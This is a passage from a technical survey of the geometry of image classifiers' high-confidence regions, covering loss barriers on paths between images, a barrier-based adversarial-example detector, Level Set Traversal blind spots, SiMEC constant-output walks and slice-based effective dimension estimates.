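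At a fraction t of the way along the line from A to B′, the lead is 10 − 10t + 8t². It is lowest at t = 0.625, where the loss is 0.00103, just above the threshold. A second round moves the point at t = 0.625 by 0.5 perpendicular to the segment. The formula for s is symmetric in x, so the mirror image of that move repairs the segment from B′ to C. The finished path has four straight segments, and the loss along it never exceeds about 0.00035.

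The loss is above δ for about an eighth of the segment from A to B′. Anyone who checked only the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it would have missed this second barrier and accepted the two-segment path, because the loss at those points is 0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.0009.

### Paths between photographs and between synthetic images

In GoogLeNet, one round was enough to join two photographs of jackfruit, leaving only secondary barriers below 0.001. In further examples from GoogLeNet and ResNet18, Vrabel and colleagues found that the highest loss on the bent path was at least ten times lower than on the straight line. Some ResNet18 pairs had almost no barrier to begin with. Results were similar for a vision transformer and several smaller networks, and the researchers report finding a path for every pair they tried.

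B′ looks almost the same as B. The largest pixel value in their difference is 1–5% of the largest in the original image. The rest of the bent path also differs little from the unbent one. The image at a fraction t of the way from A to B′ equals the image at the same fraction from A to B, plus t(B′ − B). The bent path is still a cross-fade, with one faint pattern added that grows stronger towards B′ and then fades again.

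Halfway along the path, the image looks to a person like a double exposure of two jackfruit photographs, and the added pattern brings the loss close to zero. Vrabel and colleagues note that their procedure resembles the search for an adversarial example. Similar patterns can make a network assign an image to an unrelated class, so a path may be found partly because the network is sensitive to small patterns. One test would be to measure how strong a pattern must be to give B an unrelated label with equally low loss.

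The two synthetic golf-ball images look much less alike, but Vrabel and colleagues joined them in a single round. After the optimisation, they found no secondary barriers almost down to the limit of numerical precision. They attribute this to the near-zero loss of both images. If an image's class logit is far above the others, it can lose much of that lead before the loss reaches δ, so how easily two members can be joined also depends on how far inside the set they lie.

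### What a checked path proves

*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) defines two inputs as connected if a continuous path joins them and the network predicts the same class at every point on it. For the class-optimal set, the loss must be at most δ at every point. A program can check either condition at only finitely many points on the path.

A limit on how fast the loss can change would bound the loss between sample points. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance and neighbouring sample points are h apart, every point on the path is within h/2 of a sample, so its loss is at most the highest sampled loss plus Kh/2. If this sum is no greater than δ, the loss is proven to be at most δ along the whole path.

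This condition is very strict for large images. If the pixel values of two 224 by 224 images typically differ by 0.3, the images are about 116 apart, and 500 sample points leave gaps of about 0.23. With a highest sampled loss of 0.0005, K would have to be below about 0.004. But an attack that changes a confident label within a distance of 3 raises the loss by about 0.7, so K is at least 0.2 somewhere in the input space. A proof would need a much smaller bound on K that holds near the path. Without one, we know only that the sampled images stayed below the threshold. A narrow spike in the loss between them is possible, though the smooth loss curves make it seem unlikely.

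A proven path would also show only that its two endpoints lie in the same connected piece of the set. The endpoints in these experiments were photographs chosen for their low loss or images made by a search, and other members could lie in a separate piece. A failed search does not prove that there is no path. The method also finds paths in an untrained ResNet18, so finding a path is not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything about the class.

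### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues needed more than one round to join a photograph of a golf ball to the image of a revolver that GoogLeNet classifies as a golf ball. After the first round, the loss on both new segments was still well above 0.001, so they repeated the procedure on each segment. The final path therefore had more bends than the one between the jackfruits.

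To see whether this was typical, they measured the loss along straight lines for 5,000 pairs of each kind. They selected seven pairs of ImageNet validation photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, then discarded the two pairs in each class whose losses differed most. For the adversarial pairs, they paired a photograph of the class with a photograph from another randomly chosen class, altered by 512 steps of optimisation. They computed the loss at 250 points along each line. In the table, "height" is the highest loss on the line, and "gap" is the height minus the higher of the two endpoint losses.

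| Pair | Mean height | Median height | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One real, one adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

At the median height of the loss barrier, the class probability falls to 17% between two real images and to 0.25% between a real image and an adversarial one.

Subtracting the endpoint losses makes the difference larger, but those losses are not small. The worse endpoint has an average loss of 1.27 for real pairs and 0.63 for adversarial pairs, calculated as the mean height minus the mean gap. A loss of 1.27 corresponds to a probability of only 28%, so many of these photographs cannot be members of the class-optimal set at δ = 0.001. The statistics therefore describe ordinary photographs more than they describe members.

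Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie closer to the edge of the class-optimal set because they started as images of another class. A simpler possibility is that the difference comes from what the blended images show. Two real images of one class show the same kind of object, whereas a cross-fade from a golf ball to an altered revolver still contains a visible revolver while the pattern that hides it from the network gets weaker. The comparison does not separate the effect of the attack from that of the visible content. Comparing real photographs with optimised noise, which shows no rival object, would help to separate them.

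### Using the barrier to detect attacks

The higher barriers suggested a way to detect adversarial examples:

1. For each class, store one reference image with low loss.
2. Run the network on a new image and note the predicted class.
3. Compute the loss for that class along the straight line between the new image and the reference image.
4. Add the new image's logits, sorted from highest to lowest.
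5. Give this list of numbers to a second classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones.

Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, against five attacks and compared it with five existing detectors from a 2021 benchmark. FGSM changes the image in one gradient step. BIM takes repeated small steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point near the image. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Carlini–Wagner minimises the size of the change needed for a wrong label. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best existing detector for each attack.

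| Attack | CIFAR-10: new detector | CIFAR-10: best existing | CIFAR-100: new detector | CIFAR-100: best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The new detector does best against Carlini–Wagner and much worse than the alternatives against FGSM. Vrabel and colleagues say it beats the baselines on both DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but an existing detector scored higher on DeepFool for CIFAR-100. They argue that the pattern arises because FGSM, BIM and PGD only push the image away from its correct class, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also lower the loss for a particular wrong class, which produces a clearer barrier.

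The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new detector, which used the same settings for all attacks, while the existing detectors in the benchmark were tuned for each attack. The new detector also needs only the network's output, whereas the strongest alternative needs its internal activations.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, so the accuracy figures apply only to attackers who ignore it. Vrabel and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the detector works, and they warn that it could fail against them. Such an attacker could try to lower the loss along the line to the reference image as well as at the attacked image. Some images that look like another class have no barrier along this line. For example, a blind spot looks like one thing to people, but a straight line joins it to a photograph of the predicted class at almost constant confidence.

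### How often straight lines stay in the region

Straight lines also directly test whether a region is convex. Fawzi and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with the same predicted label in random proportions. About 80% of mixtures of two photographs kept the label, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The regions are therefore not convex. The 80% refers to single mixtures, so the share of whole lines that stay inside a region may be lower but can't be higher. In one example, the straight line between two images with the same label passed through four other regions.

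Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested whole lines in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*. They trained a network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients per image as input. These numbers describe the image's main patterns at different scales. The network classified 84% of the test images correctly. They then drew a line between every pair of correctly classified test ships.

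The network labeled every sampled point "ship" on 89% of the lines between pairs of ship images. The image with the fewest such lines had 220, and these lines connected every pair, either directly or through other ship images. The tested images therefore appear to lie in one connected piece of the decision region, although the label was checked only at sampled points.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the region is star-shaped, but their data do not show that it has the centre this requires. In a disc with a small hole in the middle, most straight lines between points miss the hole, and a path around the hole joins any two points whose line crosses it. However, no point is a centre, because the hole always blocks the straight line to some other points. The 89% average and the minimum of 220 would also fit such a shape.

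Better evidence for a star shape would be a single ship image with a successful line to every other ship image. Even that would only cover the tested images, and the region contains other inputs. Not finding such an image wouldn't rule out a star shape, because the centre could be an image outside the test set. The 89% also can't be applied to a class-optimal set, because with two classes the label "ship" requires a probability of only just over 50%.

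Fawzi and colleagues offer a partial explanation, from a small CIFAR-10 network, for why so many straight lines stay inside. They identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most strongly near many different images and noise changes the label most easily. An adversarial change had 64% of its length in these directions, random noise had 25%, and the difference between two photographs had only 10%. A cross-fade therefore mostly changes the image in ways the network is less sensitive to.

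### Lines from training images to test images

*Neural Expansion* (2026), mainly by researchers at Florida State University, uses the straight-line test to study how training and test data are related. The researchers start at a training image from the class that the network predicts for a test image. They move towards the test image in steps of at most 1% of the distance, stopping if the label changes. They count a line as successful if the label stays the same all the way.

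In two networks trained on MNIST digits, 88.9% and 96.3% of the lines were successful. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, 88.5% were. Before training, the rates were between 32% and 47%, but they depended heavily on the random starting weights. For one type of digit network, they ranged from 13% to almost 100%. An untrained network that gives nearly every input the same label can easily have a high success rate, so a high rate after training is only meaningful in comparison with the rate before training.

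The researchers also report that, after training, only 0.3% to 1.2% of lines between a test image and training images of other classes kept the test image's predicted label. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a line can keep the label only if the network also gives that label to the training image at the other end, and a well-trained network rarely does that.

In a network that classifies digits, lines between two images of the digit 6 often passed through several other classes. A cross-fade between two images of the same class may therefore change label more than once, even when the network labels both images correctly.

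Misclassified test images also had many successful lines to training images of the wrongly predicted class, so a successful line does not mean that the label is correct. When an adversarial attack on an MNIST network succeeded, between 91% and 95% of the lines to the new class kept its label, compared with between 40% and 58% for a CIFAR-10 network. Some of these averages come from few images, including only 19 successful attacks of one type on MNIST. Still, they suggest that the high barriers in GoogLeNet may not be typical of simpler data.

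The researchers tested how wide the region is around a successful line by moving away from five points on it, in 20 random perpendicular directions from each. The median distance to the first label change was 1.39 times the length of the line in a network that classifies digits, and 1.01 times in one that classifies clothing. The nearest boundary may be much closer than these medians suggest, because 20 random directions out of hundreds will probably miss the few in which the network is most sensitive.

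## Moving through the set at constant confidence

The path-finding methods described so far need two members of the set to start from. Another approach starts from a single image and moves away from it in directions that leave the network's confidence unchanged. Each new input it finds is connected to the first by the path taken.

### Steps at right angles to the gradient

Let p(x) be the network's confidence in the chosen class for the image x. For a small change v to the image,

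p(x + v) ≈ p(x) + ∇p·v + ½ vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of p. If v is perpendicular to the gradient, the middle term is zero. The confidence then changes only through the last term, which is proportional to the square of the step's length. Halving the step quarters the error. Covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total error halves.

Conversely, any smooth path γ(t) along which the confidence p is constant runs perpendicular to the gradient ∇p at every point. Balasubramanian and colleagues show this by differentiating p(γ(t)) with respect to t, which gives ∇p·γ′(t) = 0. The gradient of the loss can be used equally well to find these directions, because ∇L = −∇p/p lies along the same line as ∇p.

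Adversarial attacks mostly move along this line, because confidence changes fastest in that direction. An ImageNet-sized image has 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the line, so a walk at constant confidence also needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues make this choice using a second photograph, the target, from a different class. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts at a source photograph and moves towards the target as directly as it can along the perpendicular directions. If it succeeds, the final image looks like the target, but the network still assigns it to the source's class with high confidence. They call such an image a blind spot.

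Each iteration goes as follows, with x as the current image:

1. Compute the difference to the target, Δ = x_target − x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for the source's class at x.
3. Compute c = (g·Δ)/‖g‖². The vector cg is the part of Δ that lies along the gradient.
4. Subtract this part and shorten the rest: u = η(Δ − cg), with η = 0.01.
5. Update a small correction r, which starts at zero: subtract εg from it, then limit each of its entries to between −ε and ε, with ε = 0.002.
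6. Form the new image, x + u + r.
7. If its confidence is more than 0.2 below that of the source photograph, stop and return x. Otherwise continue from the new image, for at most 400 iterations.

The length of g cancels in cg, so the projection works even where the gradient is very small. The correction r moves the image against the gradient of the loss. This raises the confidence and offsets the second-order error of step 4. In each iteration, r can change each pixel value by at most about half a brightness level out of 255. Because r carries over from one iteration to the next, it changes smoothly along the walk.

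The stopping rule allows lower confidence than the class-optimal set does. A walk that starts from a source at 99% confidence may continue down to 79%, where the loss is 0.24. Balasubramanian and colleagues rarely saw drops that large, but a blind spot may still lie outside the class-optimal set.

### One step in numbers

Suppose an image has only three values, x, y and z, and the network's score for the source's class exceeds its score for the only other class by s = 8 + 3x + 4y − z². The source is at (0, 0, 0), where s = 8. The target is at (1, −2, 2), where s = −1, so the network assigns the target to the other class.

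At the source, the gradient of the lead is (3, 4, 0), and the loss gradient points in the opposite direction. The vector from the source to the target is (1, −2, 2). Its dot product with (3, 4, 0) is −5, and the squared length of (3, 4, 0) is 25, so the part along the gradient is −0.2 × (3, 4, 0) = (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1.6, −1.2, 2). The table uses η = 0.1 to make the effect visible, and a correction of length 0.01.

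| Move from the source | New point | Lead | Loss | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.000335 | 3 |
| A tenth of the way straight to the target | (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) | 7.46 | 0.000575 | 2.70 |
| The same, without the part along the gradient | (0.16, −0.12, 0.2) | 7.96 | 0.000349 | 2.73 |
| The same, with the correction added | (0.166, −0.112, 0.2) | 8.01 | 0.000332 | 2.74 |

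The projected step loses 0.04 of the lead, compared with 0.54 for the direct step, and gets almost as close to the target. The correction then restores the lead.

A walk like this ends when the remaining difference to the target lies entirely along the gradient, because the projection then removes all of it. In this example, with the lead held at 8, the walk ends about 1.5 from the target, half the original distance. In a real network, how close a walk can get depends on how small a pattern can be and still give the target photograph the source's label.

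### How close the walks get on ImageNet

Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 source photographs from ImageNet, each with five random targets from other classes. They tested a standard ResNet-50, a small vision transformer called DeiT-S, and an adversarially trained version of each. The adversarial training used changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value.

In the table, "distance" is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Path" is the mean confidence along straight lines from the source to the final images. "Triangle" is the mean confidence over flat triangles whose corners are the source and two of its blind spots.

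| Network | Distance | Source confidence | Path | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A distance of 0.008 is about 2 brightness levels, so the final images for the standard ResNet-50 are almost indistinguishable from the targets. In one example, a photograph of a goose gradually becomes a Scottish terrier while the network remains highly confident that it shows a goose. The images for the adversarially trained networks sometimes contain visible traces of the source.

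The walks are also nearly straight. A step pointing directly at the target would cut the distance by 1%, so a hundred such steps would cut it to 37% of its earlier value. In a test on 500 images with the standard ResNet-50, the distance fell at almost exactly this rate, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. The projection therefore removes very little of the difference to the target, and much of the distance left after 400 steps remains only because the walk stopped.

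With steps five times as long, the mean distance fell to 0.004, or about one brightness level. Adding a pattern this faint to a typical target photograph is enough to make the standard network confident in the source's class. Adversarial attacks exploit this sensitivity, so a blind spot in a standard network is also an adversarial example made from the target. Level Set Traversal adds a path of high confidence from that example back to the source.

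This result depends on the correction. Without it, the final images were on average 0.093 from their targets, probably because second-order errors accumulated until many walks hit the stopping rule. A correction a tenth of the usual size was enough to reduce that distance to 0.007.

Some lines could leave the high-confidence region even though the mean path confidence is 0.96. For example, a line with full confidence along 96% of its length and none along the rest would have the same mean. The mean also fell as the walk went on, from 0.999 after 100 steps, when the images still differed clearly from their targets, to 0.96 as they came closer.

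### The space between two blind spots

In a convex set, the whole triangle between any three members belongs to the set. The mean of 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 shows that its high-confidence regions are far from convex. On average, 51% of the sampled points in a triangle had a confidence within 0.1 of the source's, and allowing a drop of 0.3 raised this only to 54%. Few points therefore have intermediate confidence. The typical triangle is roughly half inside the region and half outside, and confidence drops steeply between the two.

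Confidence in the inner part of the triangle is lower than the average suggests. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. If these form a regular triangular grid, 21 of them lie on the two edges that meet at the source. Mean confidence on those edges is 0.96, so the other 45 points must then average only about 0.37. The high-confidence region thus resembles arms extending from the source photograph, with gaps that widen towards the tips.

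In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, mean confidence over the triangle is 0.83, close to the 0.88 for the source photographs, so most of the space between the arms belongs to the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to image changes far larger than those used in training.

Part of the difference between the two networks could come from where the corners are. The adversarially trained network's blind spots are further from their targets, and triangles with less extreme corners contain more confident points. For the standard network, the triangle mean was 0.91 after 100 steps and fell steadily as the walks continued. The mean was 0.61 when its blind spots were 0.019 from their targets and 0.70 when they were 0.052 away. The adversarially trained network had a mean of 0.83 at a distance of 0.029, so the networks still differ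 at similar distances.

The evidence from other networks is less clear. In DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the triangle mean from 0.68 to 0.59, although the source photographs also had lower confidence. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks kept over 99% of triangle points within 0.1 of the source's confidence, compared with 81% for a standard network. However, their final images were five to six times as far from the targets, so their triangles covered a different part of the space.

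These numbers also describe a much wider set than the class-optimal one. A confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a loss of 0.13, over a hundred times the usual δ of 0.001. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has broad regions of fairly high confidence, but its class-optimal set at that δ may be much smaller or have a different shape.

### Why ordinary attacks meet a drop in confidence

An ordinary targeted attack can also make the network classify a photograph of a dog as a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran such attacks on the standard ResNet-50 for 1,000 pairs of photographs and measured the confidence along the straight line from the goose to the altered dog. The median confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. When Level Set Traversal produced the altered image, the median stayed close to 1 along the whole line.

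Both kinds of output are a dog with a faint pattern added. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the image is

(1 − t) × goose + t × dog + t × pattern

so the pattern is present at strength t. The confidence stays high only if the weakened pattern still works on the half-faded picture. The attack computes its pattern entirely from gradients near the finished dog, and its objective does not depend on the images along the line. Level Set Traversal uses gradients from every stage of the change and lets the correction carry over between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues credit this smoothing for the fact that a straight line often works as well as the path of the walk. Running the algorithm with and without the smoothing would test this explanation.

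The result also helps to interpret the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured between real and adversarial images in GoogLeNet. The object from another class that stays visible in the cross-fade may contribute to these barriers, but it is not enough to produce one, because the cross-fades to blind spots also contain such an object and most of them have no comparable barrier. How the pattern was computed also matters.

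### Testing the star-like claim

Balasubramanian and colleagues infer a "star-like" structure from these straight lines, with the source photograph at the centre and an arm extending towards each target. They suggest that the structure may have as many arms as there are images in all other classes.

In a star-shaped set, the straight line from the centre to any member stays inside the set. The lines in this experiment lead only to images that the algorithm found by moving almost straight out from the source. Any collection of straight lines from one point is star-shaped, whatever set contains it, so these lines cannot establish the shape of the whole set.

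The experiment with ordinary attacks shows that most of the tested photographs are not centres. The altered dogs have high confidence for "goose", but for at least half of the pairs, that confidence falls to almost zero somewhere on the line from the goose to the altered dog. The superlevel set at 90%, for example, contains both ends of such a line but not all the points between them. As in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's test with ships, some other image could still be a centre.

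The experiment supports the claim that the standard ResNet-50's region of high confidence extends in nearly straight lines from a typical ImageNet photograph to points close to almost any other photograph tried. The suggestion about the number of arms extrapolates from five targets per source, though the targets were chosen at random.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue from the number of dimensions. In a ReLU network, each logit has a constant gradient within each polytope. If a line crosses n polytopes and is perpendicular to a logit's gradient in each of them, that logit stays constant along the line. At least D − n dimensions of such directions remain. Keeping the confidence constant in this way requires all the differences between logits to stay the same, which can use up 999 dimensions per polytope when there are 1,000 classes. For ImageNet images, the argument therefore guarantees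 such a direction only for lines that cross at most 150 polytopes. It makes long straight lines of constant confidence plausible but does not prove that they lead towards any particular photograph.

### Holding every output constant

Level Set Traversal keeps one probability nearly constant and lets the others vary. Alessandro Benfenati and Alessio Marta's method keeps the network's entire output constant. It uses Riemannian geometry, in which the rule for measuring lengths, called a metric, can change from point to point.

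Let J be the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of each output with respect to each pixel value. A small change v in the image changes the output by Jv, and the squared length of that change is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v

The matrix G = JᵀJ therefore measures changes in the image by their effect on the output. Mathematicians call it the pullback of the output's metric to the input space. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue zero (Gv = 0), a small step along v has length zero by this measure, and the output stays the same to first order.

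*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) sets out the theory. The pulled-back metric generally has such zero directions, and following them sorts the inputs into "equivalence classes", each a connected set of inputs with the same output. A walk that starts in the class-optimal set and stays in one equivalence class never leaves the class-optimal set, because the output, and therefore the loss, does not change.

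Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, illustrate the method with a linear function from three inputs to two outputs:

J = (1 2 2; 3 1 5)  and  G = JᵀJ = (10 5 17; 5 5 9; 17 9 29)

where semicolons separate the rows. The vector (8, 1, −5) satisfies Jv = 0, since 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. The equivalence class of any point is therefore the straight line through it in this direction. In a nonlinear network the zero directions change from place to place, so the program has to recompute them after every step. The algorithm, called SiMEC, works like this:

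1. Compute G at the current input.
2. Find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, treating very small eigenvalues as zero.
3. Take a short step along one of these eigenvectors, or along a random combination of them.
4. Repeat from step 1.

A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues instead, and so moves to inputs with different outputs. Alternating between the two algorithms can map the inputs whose outputs fall within a given range, such as a confidence between 90% and 94%.

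The early experiments used networks with two inputs and one output, where each equivalence class is a curve. In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) extended the method to image classifiers, where the classes have hundreds of dimensions. They give 774 dimensions for the 784-pixel MNIST digits, subtracting one for each of the ten outputs. The correct number is generally 775, because only nine of the ten probabilities can vary independently, as they noted for classifiers in general in their 2021 paper.

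A regular grid over so many dimensions is impossible. By their estimate, ten rounds of branching out in every direction would produce about 10²³²⁹ points. They therefore use a random walk, choosing one random direction at each step. Such a walk rarely visits the same point twice, but after 1,000 steps in independent random directions, it is typically only about 32 step lengths from its start. Unlike Level Set Traversal, it has no target, and it may never come near the more surprising members of the set.

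### Numerical drift

A straight step along a curved equivalence class ends slightly off it, and SiMEC does not correct for this. Benfenati and Marta tested the effect in 2021 with a network trained to compute exp(x² + y² − 2), whose level sets are circles. With steps of 0.000002, the output changed by less than a millionth over 1.5 million steps. With steps of 0.05, the path was accurate for the first few steps but had degenerated within 150.

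On an exact circle, a step of length h along the tangent increases the squared radius by h², so the path drifts outward. From the starting point (0.25, 0.25), 150 steps of 0.05 increase the squared radius from 0.125 to 0.5, which doubles the radius. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but many more are needed. The 1.5 million tiny steps add only 6 × 10⁻¹² to the squared radius and still cover a distance of 3, more than a full circle.

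Moving an image back into the valid pixel range adds a further error, because that move is usually not along a zero direction. The walk also follows the function the network actually learned, which may differ from the one it was meant to learn. When Benfenati and Marta used a poorly trained network, the path was egg-shaped, even though the network's output stayed the same to six decimal places along the whole path.

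ReLU networks cause another problem, since J jumps at the boundary between two polytopes. A connected level set can cross such a boundary. For example, the level lines of max(0, x) + y bend at x = 0 without breaking. The 2024 paper nevertheless treats an equivalence class as lying within a single polytope and proposes stopping the walk when G changes abruptly. Benfenati and Marta found the check for jumps slow and suggest leaving it out for large inputs. Without the check, errors carry the walk across boundaries, and the outputs along it are very close but not identical.

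### Use on transformers, and the cost

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) applied SiMEC to a small vision transformer trained on MNIST and to BERT, a language model. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. The walk changes these embeddings, and a decoder turns the changed embeddings back into pixels.

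The decoded pictures may not have the same output as the original. Before decoding, the program limits the embeddings to the range found in real data, and neither this step nor the decoding follows the zero directions. In tests that started from 14 images of the digit 4, the network labelled some decoded pictures differently. The guarantee of constant output applies only to the embeddings along the walk, so each decoded picture has to go through the network again to check that it belongs to the set.

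The method is slow because the time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. On one A100, a fast graphics processor, 1,000 steps took an average of 339 seconds for the MNIST transformer and 7,089 seconds for BERT. On a different processor, Level Set Traversal took 102 seconds for 400 steps on a batch of 100 ImageNet pictures, or about one second per picture.

Benfenati and colleagues compared SiMEC with a method that makes random changes to an image and keeps or reverses them depending on the network's label. They built this random method themselves because there was no established alternative. In the same 339 seconds, it produced up to 36,000 images, but only about 19 per run varied enough in brightness to count as informative. All 1,000 SiMEC images passed this test. However, an image can pass without resembling anything or having the same output as the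 original.

Much of the cost is avoidable. The zero directions depend only on J, which has one row per output and therefore far fewer rows than columns. One of these rows is redundant and can be left out. If the remaining rows are independent, the formula

v − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jv

turns any direction v into one that leaves all outputs unchanged to first order. It requires inverting a matrix with only nine rows for MNIST, or 999 for ImageNet, and never forms G. When J has a single row g, the formula becomes v − g(g·v)/‖g‖², which is the projection in Level Set Traversal. The same calculation could therefore keep every output constant while moving towards a chosen target, and a small correction after each step could limit the drift.

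## Measuring how large the set is

Paths and walks show that a class-optimal set can extend far from a given photograph, but not how much of the input space it takes up. To measure this, researchers have estimated the set's effective dimension from how many dimensions a random slice of input space needs in order to meet the set. They have also tried to measure its volume, the share of all possible images that belong to it. A set can have a very high effective dimension but almost no volume.

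### Searching within random slices

Fort and colleagues restrict input optimisation to a flat slice of the input space. A slice of dimension d contains all images of the form

x = x₀ + θ₁v₁ + … + θ_d v_d

where x₀ is a starting image, v₁ to v_d are random directions at right angles to each other, and θ₁ to θ_d are numbers that the search can change. With d = 1 the slice is a line, with d = 2 a plane, and with d = D the whole space. For a class k, the method works like this:

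1. Draw d random directions and a training image x₀ from a different class.
2. Start at x₀ and use Adam to lower the loss for class k, changing only θ₁ to θ_d.
3. Record the probability of class k at the end of the search.
4. Repeat with new slices (ten per value of d in the main experiments), and for many values of d.
5. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results and read off the d at which the probability reaches 50%. Call this value d*.

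The effective dimension of the class is then D − d*. If d* is small, a search with a few adjustable numbers usually finds an input in the class, so the set must extend widely in many directions.

The class-optimal set at the usual δ is only part of the set at 50%, so its effective dimension may be lower. In some networks, certain classes had no region where confidence reached 100%, so the fitted curve levels off below one in those cases.

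### Counting dimensions

The method extends the rule that two randomly placed flat spaces of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space almost always meet if a + b is at least D. In a three-dimensional room, a line and a plane usually meet (1 + 2 = 3), but two lines usually don't (1 + 1 = 2). So if random slices of dimension d reliably meet a flat target, the target has dimension at least D − d. If a + b is less than D, the typical gap between the spaces is proportional to √((D − a − b)/D), which Fort and colleagues confirmed in a simulation.

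A class-optimal set is not flat, so the rule needs testing on other shapes. The simplest is the half-space of a two-class linear classifier. If a line is drawn in a random direction through any point x₀ outside the half-space, one end of the line enters it unless the line is parallel to the boundary. A line is enough, so d* is 1 and the effective dimension is D − 1, however far x₀ is from the half-space.

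For a linear classifier with ten classes, nine adjustable numbers are almost always enough to reach the set. Whether an input belongs to the set depends on the class's lead over each of the nine others, and each lead is a linear function of θ₁ to θ₉. Unless these functions are redundant, we can solve for values that make all nine leads as large as we like. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, every class then has an effective dimension of at least 3,063 out of 3,072, for any δ.

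### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

To handle other shapes, Fort and colleagues mark the direction from x₀ to each member of the set as a point on a sphere of radius one centered at x₀. The marked points form a patch S. A slice through x₀ meets the set exactly when it meets S.

The size of the patch is its Gaussian width,

w(S) = E[ max over u in S of g·u ]

where g is a list of D independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and E is the average over many draws of g. For each g, we find the direction in the patch that agrees with it best. The length of g is about √D, so the whole sphere has a width of about √D. If S contains only the directions within a flat space of dimension n, the best match is the projection of g onto that space, which has a length of about √n. Squaring the width thus recovers the ordinary dimension, and Fort and colleagues define the effective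 dimension as w².

The half-space passes this test too. It covers one hemisphere when seen from outside. Half the time g points into the hemisphere, and the best match has the full length of g. Otherwise the best match lies on the rim, which has one dimension fewer. The squared width is therefore about D − ½, which agrees with the slice method to within one dimension.

Effective dimension differs from ordinary dimension. For example, a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from x₀ has a width of about √D × r/R, so its effective dimension is about D(r/R)². In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the ball's ordinary dimension is 3,072, but if r is half of R, its effective dimension is about 768. Effective dimension depends on how large the set looks from the starting image, so Fort and colleagues average over many starting images.

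Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem connects width to slices. If √(D − d) is greater than w and D − d is large, the probability that a random slice of dimension d misses the patch is at least

1 − 3.5 exp(−(√(D − d) − w)²/18)

As d grows, √(D − d) shrinks towards w, and slices are no longer guaranteed to have a high chance of missing the set. Fort and colleagues assume that slices start to meet the set at the dimension d* where √(D − d*) = w. This gives w² = D − d*, the same formula as for flat spaces.

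### What a successful search proves

If slices of dimension d almost always meet the set, the theorem alone supports only the weaker conclusion that w is at least √(D − d) − 4.75. This is because its bound is above zero only if √(D − d) exceeds w by more than √(18 ln 3.5), which is about 4.75.

Suppose D is 3,072 and slices with d = 72 succeed. The counting rule gives an effective dimension of 3,000. The theorem guarantees a width of at least 54.8 − 4.75 = 50.0, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 2,500. If only half of the slices meet the set at d*, the allowance grows from 4.75 to 5.9, and the guaranteed dimension falls to about 2,390. The set is still very wide, but with this allowance, differences of a few dozen dimensions between networks are too small for the theorem to establish. The evidence for those differences is the consistency of the experiments.

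A failed search shows much less than a successful one. The optimiser may get stuck even when the slice contains members, so a better optimiser could lower d* and raise the estimate. Even if the slice contains no members, the set may still be wide. Width depends on the members that lie furthest out in each direction, so a set of isolated, closely spaced points covering the whole sphere is nearly as wide as the sphere itself, yet a random slice would almost certainly miss every point.

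The slices also extend beyond valid images, since the formula puts no limits on θ₁ to θ_d. A half-space can lie entirely outside the box of valid pixel values and still have an effective dimension of about D. In ReLU networks, the argument of Hein and colleagues about confidence far from the data applies along almost every line in a slice, so there are always some confident inputs far outside the box. The search would have to keep every pixel value in range to measure only the valid images in the set.

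### Dimensions in trained networks

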